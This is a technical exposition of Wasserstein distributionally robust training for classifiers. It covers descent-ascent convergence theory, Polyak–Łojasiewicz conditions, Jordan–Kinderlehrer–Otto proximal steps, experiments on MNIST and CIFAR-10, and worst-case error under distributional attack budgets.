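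The single loop has a risk that the double loop avoids. A small example from *Optimality conditions for nonsmooth nonconvex-nonconcave min-max problems and generative adversarial networks* (2022) shows it. In the present notation, there is a single data point at 0, the classifier is a number $\theta$, the loss is $-\theta^2+5\theta v$ and $\gamma=\tfrac12$, so

$$J(\theta,v)=-\theta^2+5\theta v-v^2.$$

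The adversary's best destination is $v=\tfrac52\theta$, which gives a robust loss of $\tfrac{21}4\theta^2$. The most robust classifier is therefore $\theta=0$, and a double loop with small steps finds it. With a single loop and both step sizes equal to 0.05, $\theta$ and $v$ spiral outward, and their distance from the solution grows by about 2.6% per step on average. Smaller equal step sizes also lead to divergence, but more slowly. If we reduce the classifier's step size to 0.025, the distance shrinks by about 1.2% per step. The adversary must update faster than the classifier so that $v$ stays close to $\tfrac52\theta$.

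### The convergence theorem

Let $R(\theta)=\max_TJ(\theta,T)$ be the robust loss, and let $B$ be the greatest rate at which the gradient of $\ell$ can change as $\theta$ and $v$ change. The gradient of $J$ in either variable then changes at a rate of at most $M=B+1/\gamma$. The theorem also uses a constant $\mu>0$ from a condition on the adversary's problem, explained below, and the ratio $\kappa=M/\mu$. Cheng and colleagues set

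$$\eta=\frac1M,\qquad \alpha=\frac1{40\,\kappa^2M},$$

and prove that within

$$K=\frac{320\,\kappa^2M\,\Delta}{\varepsilon^2}$$

steps, descent-ascent reaches a classifier at which the gradient of $R$ has norm at most $\varepsilon$. At the same step, the gradient of $J$ has norm at most $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ in $\theta$ and at most $\varepsilon/\kappa$ in $T$. The constant $\Delta$ depends on the starting point. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many steps.

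The proof follows the quantity

$$V=R(\theta)+\tfrac18\big(R(\theta)-J(\theta,T)\big),$$

in which the second term measures how far the current map falls short of the best one. Because of this shortfall, the classifier's gradient differs from the true gradient of $R$, but by at most $\kappa$ times the norm of $\partial_TJ$. When the classifier's gradient is badly wrong, $\partial_TJ$ is therefore large, and the next ascent step reduces the shortfall by a lot. With the step sizes above, this gain outweighs the harm, and every step lowers $V$ by at least

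$$\frac\alpha8\Big(\|\nabla R(\theta)\|^2+2\kappa^2\|\partial_TJ(\theta,T)\|^2\Big).$$

Since $V$ never falls below the lowest robust loss, the gradients cannot stay large forever.

The bound grows quickly near the curvature threshold $1/L$ from the analysis of WRM. If $B$ and $L$ are both 1, then $\mu=1/\gamma-1$, and $\kappa^2M$ is 27 for $\gamma=0.5$ but 762 for $\gamma=0.9$. Even in the first case, with $\Delta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 86 million steps. The step sizes are also conservative. In the example with one data point, the theorem requires a classifier step 656 times smaller than the adversary's, although a step half the size of the adversary's is small enough when $\eta=0.05$.

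Sinha and colleagues' theorem for WRM implies on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ steps, compared with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for Cheng and colleagues. But Sinha and colleagues use random training examples at each step, whereas Cheng and colleagues assume exact averages over $P$. The better rate comes from the absence of noise, not from the single loop. For noisy gradients, *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026) claims that descent-ascent is not optimal under the same kind of condition.

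### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

The theorem makes three assumptions about the loss. The constant $B$ must be finite, the adversary must have a unique best destination for almost every input, and the search for that destination must satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. For an input $x$, write

$$h(v)=\ell(\theta,v)-\frac1{2\gamma}\|v-x\|^2$$

and let $h^*$ be its maximum. The PL condition is

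$$\tfrac12\|\nabla h(v)\|^2\ \ge\ \mu\,\big(h^*-h(v)\big)\qquad\text{for all }v.$$

The PL condition means that $h$ has a slope wherever it is below its maximum, and that the slope is steeper the farther below it is. Gradient ascent therefore cannot get stuck on a plateau or at a lower peak. Descent-ascent can still fail to converge, as the example with equal step sizes shows. *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (2026) claims this more generally.

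A strongly concave $h$ satisfies the PL condition, but an $h$ that curves upward in places can satisfy it too. For example, the loss $3\cos^2v$ on a line has curvature up to 6, so $h$ is strongly concave for every input only if $\gamma<\tfrac16$. With $\gamma=\tfrac12$ and the input $x=0$, $h(v)=3\cos^2v-v^2$ curves upward near $v=1.6$, but its slope is zero only at the maximum and the PL condition holds. With the same $\gamma$ and $x=1$, the condition fails because $h$ has its maximum near 0.26 and a second, lower peak near 2.46.

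Cheng and colleagues say that their theory applies to all values of $\gamma$, because they can assume the PL condition where strong concavity fails. Whether this assumption can hold depends on $P$. Any point $v$ is a stationary point of $h$ for some input, namely

$$x=v-\gamma\,\nabla_v\ell(\theta,v),$$

where the slope of the loss and the pull of the penalty cancel. If the PL condition holds for this input, $v$ must be the maximum, so $h$ cannot curve upward there. If $P$ has a positive density everywhere, as a normal distribution does, the argument covers every $v$. With a unique maximizer, it then follows that $h$ is strongly concave with the same constant $\mu$. For such a $P$, the PL condition is no weaker than strong concavity, and the theorem does not extend to larger $\gamma$. It does extend if $P$ leaves out the troublesome inputs, such as those near 1 in the cosine example, or if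 $P$ is a finite sample, for which the condition has to hold only at the training examples.

Cheng and colleagues suggest replacing the condition at each input with one that holds on average over $P$. If the average condition must hold for every map $T$, it is nearly as strong as the original, since $T$ can equal the best map everywhere except near one input. A condition only on the maps reached during training would be weaker. *A first-order method for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems under a local Kurdyka-Lojasiewicz condition* (2025) also relies on a local version of a related condition.

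### Deep classifiers with a weak penalty

With a large $\gamma$, a deep classifier can violate each assumption. Even the linear classifier from the discussion of WRM, with weights of length 5, violates the PL condition at $\gamma=0.4$. For the data point with margin 4, $h$ has a local peak 0.98 below its global maximum. The slope at that peak is zero, so no positive $\mu$ satisfies the inequality. A network's loss can have many such peaks around a single image.

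The maximizer may also not be unique. An image of a 4 might be equally close to the regions that the network labels as 7 and as 9. As training changes $\theta$, the best destination jumps from one region to the other, and $R$ has a kink where the two are tied. Minimizing $R$ can lead to such a tie, because reducing the loss from one attack lowers $R$ only until another attack becomes worse.

*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives an example of a solution at a kink. The objective is $0.2\,\theta v-\cos v$, with $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$ and $v$ between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$. The most robust choice is $\theta=0$, with a worst-case value of 1 at both $v=\pi$ and $v=-\pi$. At these two values of $v$, the gradient in $\theta$ is $\pm0.63$, so the solution is not a stationary point. Descent-ascent with small steps from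 $\theta=0$ and $v=1$ follows the peak near $\pi$ and pushes $\theta$ to $-1$. It ends at $v=2.94$ with a value of 0.39, so the classifier appears more robust than at $\theta=0$, but it is less robust because the true worst case for $\theta=-1$ is 1.65, at $v=-3.34$.

ReLU networks violate the first assumption because they have no finite $B$. Smooth activations solve only part of the problem, since the theorem needs one $B$ for all $\theta$. For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, the curvature in the input can reach $\|\theta\|^2/4$, which grows without limit as the weights grow, so the theorem can apply only if training keeps the weights bounded. Large weights are also a problem for the PL condition. With $\gamma=8$, the value that Cheng and colleagues use for MNIST, this classifier stays below the threshold only while $\|\theta\|<0.71$.

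### Stationary points and the order of play

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem, like the one for WRM, guarantees only an approximate stationary point of $R$, which may be a poor local minimum or a saddle. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) shows that if a density is a local maximizer for a fixed classifier and the optimal transport map from $P$ to it is invertible, then that map satisfies $\partial_TJ=0$. The converse fails above the curvature threshold, because a map that sends inputs to lower peaks or even local minima of $h$ also satisfies the equation.

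The adversary's distribution at a stationary point also may not be hard for other classifiers. In the example with $J=-\theta^2+5\theta v-v^2$, the point $(0,0)$ solves the min-max problem. But if the adversary stays at $v=0$, the objective is $-\theta^2$, and $\theta=0$ is the classifier's worst response. The most robust classifier can therefore be bad on its own worst-case distribution. For $\theta$ and $v$ between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, the min-max value is 0 and the max-min value is $-\delta^2$. With no limit on $\theta$, the max-min value is minus infinity.

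The gap arises because the loss is not convex in $\theta$. *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (2023) therefore treats such problems as sequential games, in which the second player sees the first player's choice; in robust training, the classifier moves first.

Cheng and colleagues also analyze the max-min problem, where the adversary moves first. The updates are the same, except that the classifier now takes the larger steps. They prove the same rate of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ if the average loss at the moved points is strongly convex in $\theta$ for every map the algorithm visits. The loss on an individual example need not be convex.

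A linear classifier with a squared penalty on its weights satisfies this condition, but a network with a hidden layer generally does not. Swapping two hidden units changes $\theta$ without changing the network's output. A strongly convex loss has only one minimizer, which any swap would have to leave unchanged, so all the units in the layer would have to be identical there.

For losses that are not convex in $\theta$ even on average, they change the map's update. The map moves part of the way toward the maximizer over $U$ of

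$$J(\theta,U)-\frac1{2s}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\|U(x)-T(x)\|^2.$$

If $s$ is small enough, the extra penalty makes this problem strongly concave for any $\gamma$. The rate in the number of such moves is again $\varepsilon^{-2}$, provided that the matrix

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\partial^2_{\theta\theta}\ell+\partial^2_{\theta v}\ell\,\Big(\big(\tfrac1s+\tfrac1\gamma\big)I-\partial^2_{vv}\ell\Big)^{-1}\partial^2_{v\theta}\ell\Big]$$

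is positive definite with a fixed margin. The first term is the curvature of the loss in $\theta$, which may be negative. The second is large if a small change in the classifier strongly changes the direction that the adversary prefers. This condition is called interaction dominance.

With $s=\tfrac14$, the expression is $-2+25/6\approx2.17$, so the example satisfies the condition. The method therefore approaches $(0,0)$, the only stationary point, although this point does not solve the max-min problem. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the two problems may not be equivalent, and justify the approach on the grounds that the problems share stationary points.

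### Particles and a network that matches them

In practice, Cheng and colleagues store one particle $v_i$ for each training example $x_i$, starting at $v_i=x_i$. Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of $m$ examples and move each of their particles by one gradient step.
2. Update the classifier with the average gradient at the positions the particles had before this move.
3. Update a network $T_w$, with weights $w$, to reduce the matching loss
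$$\frac1m\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\|T_w(x_i)-v_i\|^2.$$

The third step is ordinary regression with the particles as targets. FlowDRO instead trains its network to raise the classifier's loss, which requires gradients through the flow. The matching network can start learning before the particles have converged, and once trained, it can move new inputs.

The classifier trains only on the particles, so errors in the network affect the generated samples but not the classifier. Those errors can turn a strong attack into a weak one. In the earlier example with the loss $|v|$, the best map sends inputs just below and just above zero in opposite directions. A network too smooth to separate them minimizes its matching loss by sending both near 0, where $|v|$ is small.

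The theory covers only part of this algorithm. If every batch contains all the examples, the first two steps are exactly descent-ascent with the empirical distribution as $P$, and the theorem applies if its assumptions hold. Even then, it does not show how close the result is to a solution for the population, and it does not cover the network. Smaller batches add noise and change the relative speed of the classifier and the adversary. With 1,000 examples and batches of 100, the classifier takes ten steps for every step of a given particle, but the min-max theorem requires the adversary to be faster.

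### From 200 points to images

In the first experiment, a regression problem, Cheng and colleagues drew 200 points from a square of side length 2 centred at the origin. The correct response is a smooth bump around the origin, and the model is a logistic function of $\langle\theta,x\rangle$. The correct response changes as a point moves, unlike a fixed label.

The experiments compared descent-ascent with a double loop that solves the inner problem by a quasi-Newton method, which estimates curvature from successive gradients. Both methods started at the same point, stopped when both gradient norms were below $10^{-5}$, and reached the same stationary point. At $\gamma=0.5$, they took 751 and 752 classifier steps, but descent-ascent computed the gradients for all the particles 751 times and the double loop 1,078 times, or 44% more. At $\gamma=1$, they took 640 and 643 classifier steps, and the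 double loop again needed more gradients.

The saving is modest because the double loop also started each search from the previous destinations. It needed up to eight gradient evaluations per search early on, but the average gradually fell to one, so it became almost a single loop. WRM restarts every search at the original input, so it does not have this advantage.

The gradient norms fell exponentially, much faster than the theorem guarantees. Convergence also depended little on which side took larger steps. When the classifier's step size was twice the adversary's instead of half, the method still converged, in 373 steps at $\gamma=0.5$ and 240 at $\gamma=2$. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the problem is nearly strongly convex in $\theta$ and strongly concave in $T$, at least near the solution; if so, it is not a hard test of the method.

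Cheng, Zhu and Xie apply descent-ascent to a portfolio of six exchange-traded funds, where the adversary moves simulated daily returns. One can check the curvature threshold here because their loss, a smoothed shortfall below a target return, has curvature in the returns of at most the sum of the squared portfolio weights, which lies between $1/6$ for equal weights and 1 for a single fund. Of the values they tried, $\gamma=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.1$ are below the threshold for every portfolio, and $\gamma=10$ is above it for every portfolio. As expected, larger values of $\gamma$ shifted the simulated returns further toward losses.

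Cheng and colleagues represented each image by an autoencoder code of 32 numbers for MNIST and 256 for CIFAR-10. The classifier network has two hidden layers and takes this code as input. They first trained the autoencoder and the classifier on the full training sets, then ran descent-ascent on 1,000 MNIST images and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. The matching network receives the label along with the code, so it represents a separate map for each class.

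The MNIST experiment used $\gamma=8$, equal step sizes of 0.01 and momentum, which adds a share of the previous update to each new one. After a short warm-up, both gradient norms and the matching loss fell steadily for batches of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 images. They fell more slowly without momentum. The CIFAR-10 experiment, with equal step sizes of 0.001, behaved similarly. Both experiments converged without the large difference in step sizes that the theorem requires. Small gradients show that the particles and the classifier are near a stationary point, but the particles may not have reached global maxima.

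Cheng and colleagues then applied the matching network to test images and decoded the results. The MNIST digits change gradually toward other digits, and the CIFAR-10 objects also change in recognizable ways. The MNIST pictures are not typical, because Cheng and colleagues chose the image with the largest pixel change from each of five classes. The path of each test image looks similar to that of its nearest training image, which suggests that the network generalizes beyond the training examples.

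These results do not include the robust classifier's accuracy on ordinary or attacked test images. The labels shown with the generated images come from the initial classifier, before robust training, so errors in these labels are not evidence of whether the training helped. The next section covers tests of robust accuracy for both particles and learned maps.

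## Proximal steps in the space of distributions

Descent-ascent moves each destination separately, along the gradient at its current position. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Zhu and colleagues instead treat the whole distribution as one variable and improve it by proximal steps. A proximal step looks for the best new distribution, but subtracts a penalty for its distance from the previous one. For a fixed classifier, the adversary's objective is still

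$$F(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta,v)-\frac1{2\gamma}W_2(P,Q)^2.$$

### The Jordan–Kinderlehrer–Otto step

Steps of this kind come from physics, where the Fokker–Planck equation describes how the probability density of a randomly moving particle changes over time. In *The Variational Formulation of the Fokker–Planck Equation*, Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto (1998) replaced continuous time with short steps of size $s$. In each step, the new distribution minimizes an energy plus $1/(2s)$ times the squared Wasserstein distance to the previous distribution. They proved that the sequence converges to the solution of the equation as $s$ shrinks to zero. The heat equation and the porous medium equation have the same structure, as Lee (2014) recalls in *On the Jordan-Kinderlehrer-Otto scheme*.

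The adversary maximizes instead of minimizing, so its version of the step is

$$Q_{k+1}\ \text{ maximizes }\ F(Q)-\frac1{2s}W_2(Q,Q_k)^2.$$

This expression penalizes two distances. The penalty inside $F$ keeps $Q$ near the reference distribution $P$ at every step. The other keeps $Q$ near the previous iterate and vanishes once the distribution stops changing.

FlowDRO's blocks have only the second penalty, which is why three of them moved a point from 1 to 8 in the earlier example with the loss $\tfrac12v^2$. With the first penalty included and $\gamma=s=0.5$, the first three steps move the point to 1.33, 1.56 and 1.70, and further steps converge to 2, the solution of the penalised problem.

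*The Wasserstein Proximal Gradient Algorithm* (2020) compares gradient and proximal steps to Euler's two methods for differential equations. A gradient step is a forward step, which uses the slope at the starting point, and a proximal step is a backward step, which uses the slope at the end point. Backward steps are more stable. Suppose the loss is flat, $\gamma=0.01$ and both step sizes are 0.05. A gradient step on the penalty moves the point past its original position to four times its previous distance on the other side, while a proximal step divides the distance by 6. However, each proximal step requires solving an optimization problem over distributions.

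### Squared distance along ordinary geodesics

To prove that proximal steps converge quickly, we would like $F$ to be strongly concave along some curve between any two distributions. The simplest curve is a mixture, which gives weight $1-t$ to $Q_0$ and $t$ to $Q_1$. $F$ is concave along mixtures for every $\gamma$, but not always strongly concave. For example, $F$ is linear in $Q$ if $P$ has all its mass at one point.

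Another way to get from $Q_0$ to $Q_1$ is to move the mass. If $S$ is an optimal transport map from $Q_0$ to $Q_1$, sending each point $x$ to $(1-t)x+tS(x)$ gives a curve of distributions called a geodesic. It is a shortest path in the Wasserstein distance of order 2.

On a line, squared distance from $P$ is strongly convex along geodesics, because optimal maps preserve the order of points. In the plane it can fail to be convex at all. The chapter *Convex Functionals in P_p(X)* has an example with two atoms of equal mass in each distribution:

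- $P$ has atoms at $(0,0)$ and $(0,-2)$.
- $Q_0$ has atoms at $(0,0)$ and $(2,1)$.
- $Q_1$ has atoms at $(0,0)$ and $(-2,1)$.

The optimal map from $Q_0$ to $Q_1$ sends $(0,0)$ to $(-2,1)$ and $(2,1)$ to $(0,0)$. The first row of the table gives the squared distance from $P$ along the resulting geodesic.

| $t$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary geodesic | 4.50 | 4.05 | 4.25 | 4.05 | 4.50 |
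| Generalised geodesic centred at $P$ | 4.50 | 2.82 | 2.50 | 2.82 | 4.50 |

The bump in the middle of the first row occurs because the optimal transport plan pairs the atoms of $P$ with those of $Q_t$ one way for $t<0.5$ and the other way for $t>0.5$. The squared distance here is the minimum of two convex functions, and such a minimum can have a kink that points up. Adding a multiple of a smooth convex function cannot remove such a kink, so the curvature has no lower bound.

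This reflects a general property of the space. Ambrosio, Gigli and Savaré (2005), in *Gradient Flows in Metric Spaces and in the Space of Probability Measures*, explain that the convexity inequality for squared distance characterizes spaces without positive curvature. The Wasserstein space of order 2 satisfies the opposite inequality, as a sphere does.

### Generalised geodesics centred at P

The way out is to use a different curve. Let $T_0$ and $T_1$ be the optimal maps from $P$ to $Q_0$ and $Q_1$. The generalised geodesic centred at $P$ is

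$$Q_t=\big((1-t)T_0+tT_1\big)_\#P.$$

Each point of $P$ has two destinations, one for each distribution, and the curve moves the mass in a straight line between them. Brenier's theorem provides the maps if $P$ has a density, and optimal couplings replace them otherwise.

In the example, $T_0$ and $T_1$ both send $(0,-2)$ to $(0,0)$. $T_0$ sends $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$, and $T_1$ sends it to $(-2,1)$, so one atom stays in place and the other moves along a horizontal line. The second row of the table gives the resulting squared distance from $P$, which has no bump.

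Ambrosio and colleagues show that the averaged map stays optimal for every $t$. The squared distance is therefore an ordinary average of squared lengths, and expanding the square gives

$$W_2(P,Q_t)^2=(1-t)W_2(P,Q_0)^2+t\,W_2(P,Q_1)^2-t(1-t)\,D^2,$$

where $D^2=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\|T_0(x)-T_1(x)\|^2$. In the example $D^2=8$, so at $t=0.5$ the squared distance is $4.5-\tfrac14\cdot8=2.5$. The maps $T_0$ and $T_1$ also define a coupling of $Q_0$ and $Q_1$, so $D$ is at least $W_2(Q_0,Q_1)$.

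Now suppose the loss curves upward at a rate of at most $L$ as the input moves. Along the same curve, the expected loss can fall below the straight line between its end values by at most $\tfrac L2t(1-t)D^2$. Combining the two estimates gives

$$F(Q_t)\ \ge\ (1-t)F(Q_0)+tF(Q_1)+\frac\mu2\,t(1-t)\,D^2,\qquad \mu=\frac1\gamma-L.$$

If the penalty outweighs the curvature of the loss, so that $\mu>0$, $F$ is strongly concave along these curves. It then has a unique maximizer $Q^*$. Applying the inequality to the curve from $Q$ to $Q^*$ and letting $t$ approach 1 also gives

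$$F(Q^*)-F(Q)\ \ge\ \frac\mu2\,W_2(Q,Q^*)^2.$$

### Exponential convergence and the size of the step

For exact proximal steps, a short argument now gives exponential convergence. Since $Q_{k+1}$ is the best choice in its step, it does at least as well there as $Q^*$:

$$F(Q_{k+1})-\frac1{2s}W_2(Q_{k+1},Q_k)^2\ \ge\ F(Q^*)-\frac1{2s}W_2(Q^*,Q_k)^2.$$

Dropping the second term on the left and using the previous inequality,

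$$\frac\mu2\,W_2(Q_{k+1},Q^*)^2\ \le\ F(Q^*)-F(Q_{k+1})\ \le\ \frac1{2s}\,W_2(Q_k,Q^*)^2.$$

Each step therefore divides the squared distance to the worst-case distribution by at least $s\mu$, so the distance shrinks if $s>1/\mu$. The theorem of Zhu and colleagues requires the stricter condition $s>36/\mu$, under which an exact step divides the squared distance by more than 36.

Surprisingly, the guarantee requires a large step, which makes the proximal term weak. At $s=36/\mu$, the term's weight $1/s$ is already only $1/36$ of $\mu$, the scale set by the concavity of $F$. Without the proximal term, a single exact step would solve the inner problem. In the range that the theorem covers, the term therefore makes little difference to the problem in each step.

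Small steps are difficult because the generalised geodesics are centred at $P$, while the proximal term measures distance from $Q_k$, which need not be convex along these curves. Measuring the step between maps instead, as the average of $\|T_{k+1}(x)-T_k(x)\|^2$, avoids the problem because this is an ordinary squared norm. Standard theory then gives convergence for every $s>0$, and each exact step divides the distance to the best map by at least $1+s\mu$.

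### The number of steps for the whole problem

The inner loop finds the distribution for one classifier. Zhu and colleagues also bound the computation needed to reach an approximate stationary point of the whole min-max problem, which is also the goal for descent-ascent. They give bounds for non-smooth losses, smooth losses, and a scheme that alternates between updating the classifier and the distribution.

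Suppose the loss is non-smooth in $\theta$, with V-shaped kinks like that of $|\theta|$, but has bounded downward curvature. The robust loss $R(\theta)$, the maximum of $F$ over $Q$, then has the same property. The gradient jumps at a kink, so it need not become small near a solution. A weaker goal is to finish near a point where some average of the neighbouring slopes has norm at most $\varepsilon$. The standard analysis of subgradient descent, which uses any one of the available slopes at a kink, gives on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ classifier steps. Each step requires the inner maximum only up to an error of order $\varepsilon^2$. If the proximal steps converge exponentially, the number needed to reach this accuracy is proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

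If the loss is smooth and $\mu>0$, then $R$ is also smooth, and ordinary gradient descent needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps. The inner loop again adds a logarithmic factor. The alternating scheme avoids this factor by taking a single proximal step after each classifier step, starting from the previous distribution. A small classifier step moves the worst-case distribution only slightly, and the proximal step removes most of the remaining error, so the errors do not accumulate.

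| Setting | Classifier steps | Proximal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smooth loss | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $\varepsilon^{-4}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Smooth loss, full inner loop | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Smooth loss, alternating | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |

For $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, the first row comes to 100 million classifier steps and the others to 10,000. The alternating scheme has the same rate as descent-ascent, but its rounds may take more computation because a proximal step may need many gradient steps on the map, while descent-ascent takes one per round.

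The non-smooth case does not cover all non-smooth losses. The condition $\mu>0$ limits how fast the loss curves upward in the input, so it rules out V-shaped kinks in the input and allows only kinks like that of $-|v|$. The hinge loss of a linear classifier has a V-shaped kink in both variables, so it fails the condition on the input. ReLU networks generally fail both conditions, because a negative weight after a unit inverts its kink.

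### What the distributional view adds

The condition $\mu>0$ is the curvature threshold of WRM, whose pointwise search then already finds the worst-case distribution exponentially fast, without any geodesics.

One might hope that strong concavity over distributions holds in cases where the pointwise version fails. For an expected loss it cannot. Let $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ each have all their mass at one point. The generalised geodesic between them then consists of single points too, and at the distribution with all its mass at $v$ the objective equals

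$$\ell(\theta,v)-\frac1{2\gamma}\|v-m\|^2-\text{constant},$$

where $m$ is the mean of $P$. If $F$ is strongly concave along all these curves, this function must be strongly concave in $v$, which is the condition for WRM. So for this objective the theory of Zhu and colleagues doesn't make larger perturbations tractable.

The proximal view is more useful when the objective doesn't split into one problem per input. Suppose the adversary also gets a reward of $\varepsilon$ times the entropy $-\int q\log q$, which favours spread-out distributions. The entropy depends on how neighbouring points move relative to each other, so no pointwise search can find the best map. For a standard normal $P$ on a line, a loss with slope $a$, $\gamma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.75$, the best map is $T(x)=1.5x+a$. Without the entropy it would be $T(x)=x+a$, which shifts the distribution but keeps its width. Ambrosio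 and colleagues prove that negative entropy is convex along generalised geodesics, so the reward preserves the strong concavity of $F$.

Proximal steps also have a clearer purpose when the objective includes an entropy term. *Linear convergence of proximal descent schemes on the Wasserstein space* (2024) proves exponential convergence for several proximal schemes in this setting. According to the same paper, a scheme that replaces the entropy with its linear approximation at the current distribution should not be expected to converge, because the entropy is not smooth in this space. In a related approach, *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) samples from worst-case distributions with algorithms that combine gradient flows and Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample by a random walk.

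In practice, a neural network or a set of particles only approximates each proximal step. *Inexact JKO and proximal-gradient algorithms in the Wasserstein space* (2025) proves that the distributions still converge in a weak sense if the errors stay under control. It does not establish how large the errors of existing solvers are, so such a theorem does not yet certify a particular trained network.

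### A mixture in the plane

Zhu and colleagues first tested the proximal term on two-dimensional data from a mixture with 25 components. At the end of training, the norm of the classifier's gradient was between 0.085 and 0.107 with the proximal term, and between 0.53 and 1.61 without it.

The theorem does not cover the experiment. The penalty had weight $1/\gamma=0.02$, so $\mu$ was at most 0.02 and the theorem would require a step size $s$ of more than 1,800, but Zhu and colleagues used $s=5$. The condition $\mu>0$ is also hard to meet at this penalty weight. Even a linear classifier with the logistic loss satisfies it only if its weight vector has norm below 0.28.

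At $s=5$ the proximal term is strong. Moving a point 2 units from its position in the previous round incurs a penalty of 0.4, while being 2 units from its original position incurs only 0.04. Without the proximal term, a point can jump back and forth between distant peaks of the loss as its best destination changes with the classifier, and each jump abruptly changes the classifier's gradient. The term suppresses these jumps, which would explain the steadier training.

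The proximal term can also make the gradient misleadingly small. It slows the adversary, which gives the classifier more time to adapt to the current distribution. A small gradient there is a sign of convergence only if that distribution is close to the worst case, which it was not in the earlier example with two equal peaks. The gradient norms are evidence that the proximal term stabilizes training, but not that it makes the classifier more robust.

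### Neural maps against particles on CIFAR-10

In the larger experiment, which tested robustness directly, Zhu and colleagues passed CIFAR-10 images through a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes them together. They kept the transformer's weights fixed and robustly trained only a classifier on its output features. They measured accuracy on clean data, under PGD attacks and on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog.

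All these runs used $s=\infty$, which removes the proximal term, so they do not test the Jordan–Kinderlehrer–Otto scheme. They compare three ways to solve the penalised problem: a neural transport map, particles that move directly by gradient ascent, and a combination in which the map supplies the particles' starting points.

The neural map alone was weaker than moving the particles directly, and it worked best as a starting point for them. This is evidence against replacing the particle search with a generative model during training, and it comes from researchers who had developed such models.

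A plausible reason is that each particle is optimized for a single input, while a map of limited size must use the same weights for all inputs. The map's errors usually weaken the attack, so the classifier trains on easier examples. A search that starts from the map's output can correct these errors.

The combination can also help where a search from the original input gets stuck. In the earlier example with margin 4 and $\gamma=0.4$, gradient ascent from the data point stopped close to it, but gradient ascent from any start beyond about 0.66 reaches the better peak at 1.995. A map could therefore miss that peak by more than 1.3 and still provide a useful starting point.

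The result seems to conflict with the FlowDRO experiments, in which training against a learned map beat WRM under large attacks. However, those experiments used a $\gamma$ at which WRM's search probably failed often. A learned map may be good at reaching distant regions but poor at finding the exact peak within them. If so, whether it beats particles would depend on $\gamma$ and on how many steps the particles take.

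Comparing distributions through their features takes little compute, but an attack that perturbs the features directly doesn't test the transformer. An attacker who alters an image changes the features through the transformer, which may turn a small change in the pixels into a large change in the features. If the transformer stretches some direction by a factor of 50, a change of length 0.1 in the image moves the features by 5, and a classifier that withstands feature changes of length 1 has no guarantee against it. Training the classifier alone can't help when the transformer gives two nearby images from different classes almost the same features.

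Many perturbed feature vectors may also correspond to no image, and a classifier that gives up accuracy to withstand them gains nothing in practice. Distance in feature space is a poor measure of how visible a change is, so accuracy under a feature attack is not comparable with the AutoAttack results at a limit of $8/255$ per pixel. The CIFAR-10-C test does alter the images before they pass through the transformer to the classifier, but its corruptions were not chosen to fool this classifier. The test therefore does not cover attacks that search over pixels with access to both networks.

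## Image classifiers under distributional attack

In a test over a $W_1$ or $W_2$ ball, the attacker has one budget for the whole test set and chooses how to divide it among the images. If the attacker aims to cause errors, the best division has a simple form.

### Spending the budget on the nearest errors

For a fixed classifier, let $d_i$ be the distance from test input $x_i$ to the nearest input at which the classifier fails to predict the label of $x_i$. If the classifier already gets $x_i$ wrong, $d_i=0$. A move shorter than $d_i$ causes no error, and a longer one wastes budget. The adversary therefore only has to choose the mass $w_i$ that it sends from each of the $n$ inputs to the nearest error:

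$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad 0\le w_i\le\frac1n,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,d_i^{\,p}\le\delta^p.$$

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, derive the order-1 version from strong duality and identify it as a fractional knapsack problem, where items can be split. The best strategy is to take the inputs in order of increasing distance until the budget runs out, moving only part of the last one.

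Suppose four equally weighted inputs are at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, and $\delta=0.1$. For order 1, moving the nearest input uses $0.25\cdot0.1=0.025$ of the budget and moving the second uses 0.05. The remaining 0.025 can move a mass of $0.025/0.4=0.0625$ from the third, so the worst-case error is 0.5625. The table gives the mass moved from each input.

| Order | Distance 0.1 | Distance 0.2 | Distance 0.4 | Distance 1.0 | Worst-case error |
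|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.5625 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0 | 0.4375 |
| Infinity | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

At order infinity, the limit of standard adversarial training, the attacker reaches only the first input.

The dual gives the same value. For each input, the adversary either stays put or gains one error at a price of $\lambda d_i$, so for order 1 the worst-case error is

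$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\delta+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,\,1-\lambda d_i)\Big\}.$$

In the example the minimum is at $\lambda=2.5$, where the expression equals $0.25+0.3125=0.5625$.

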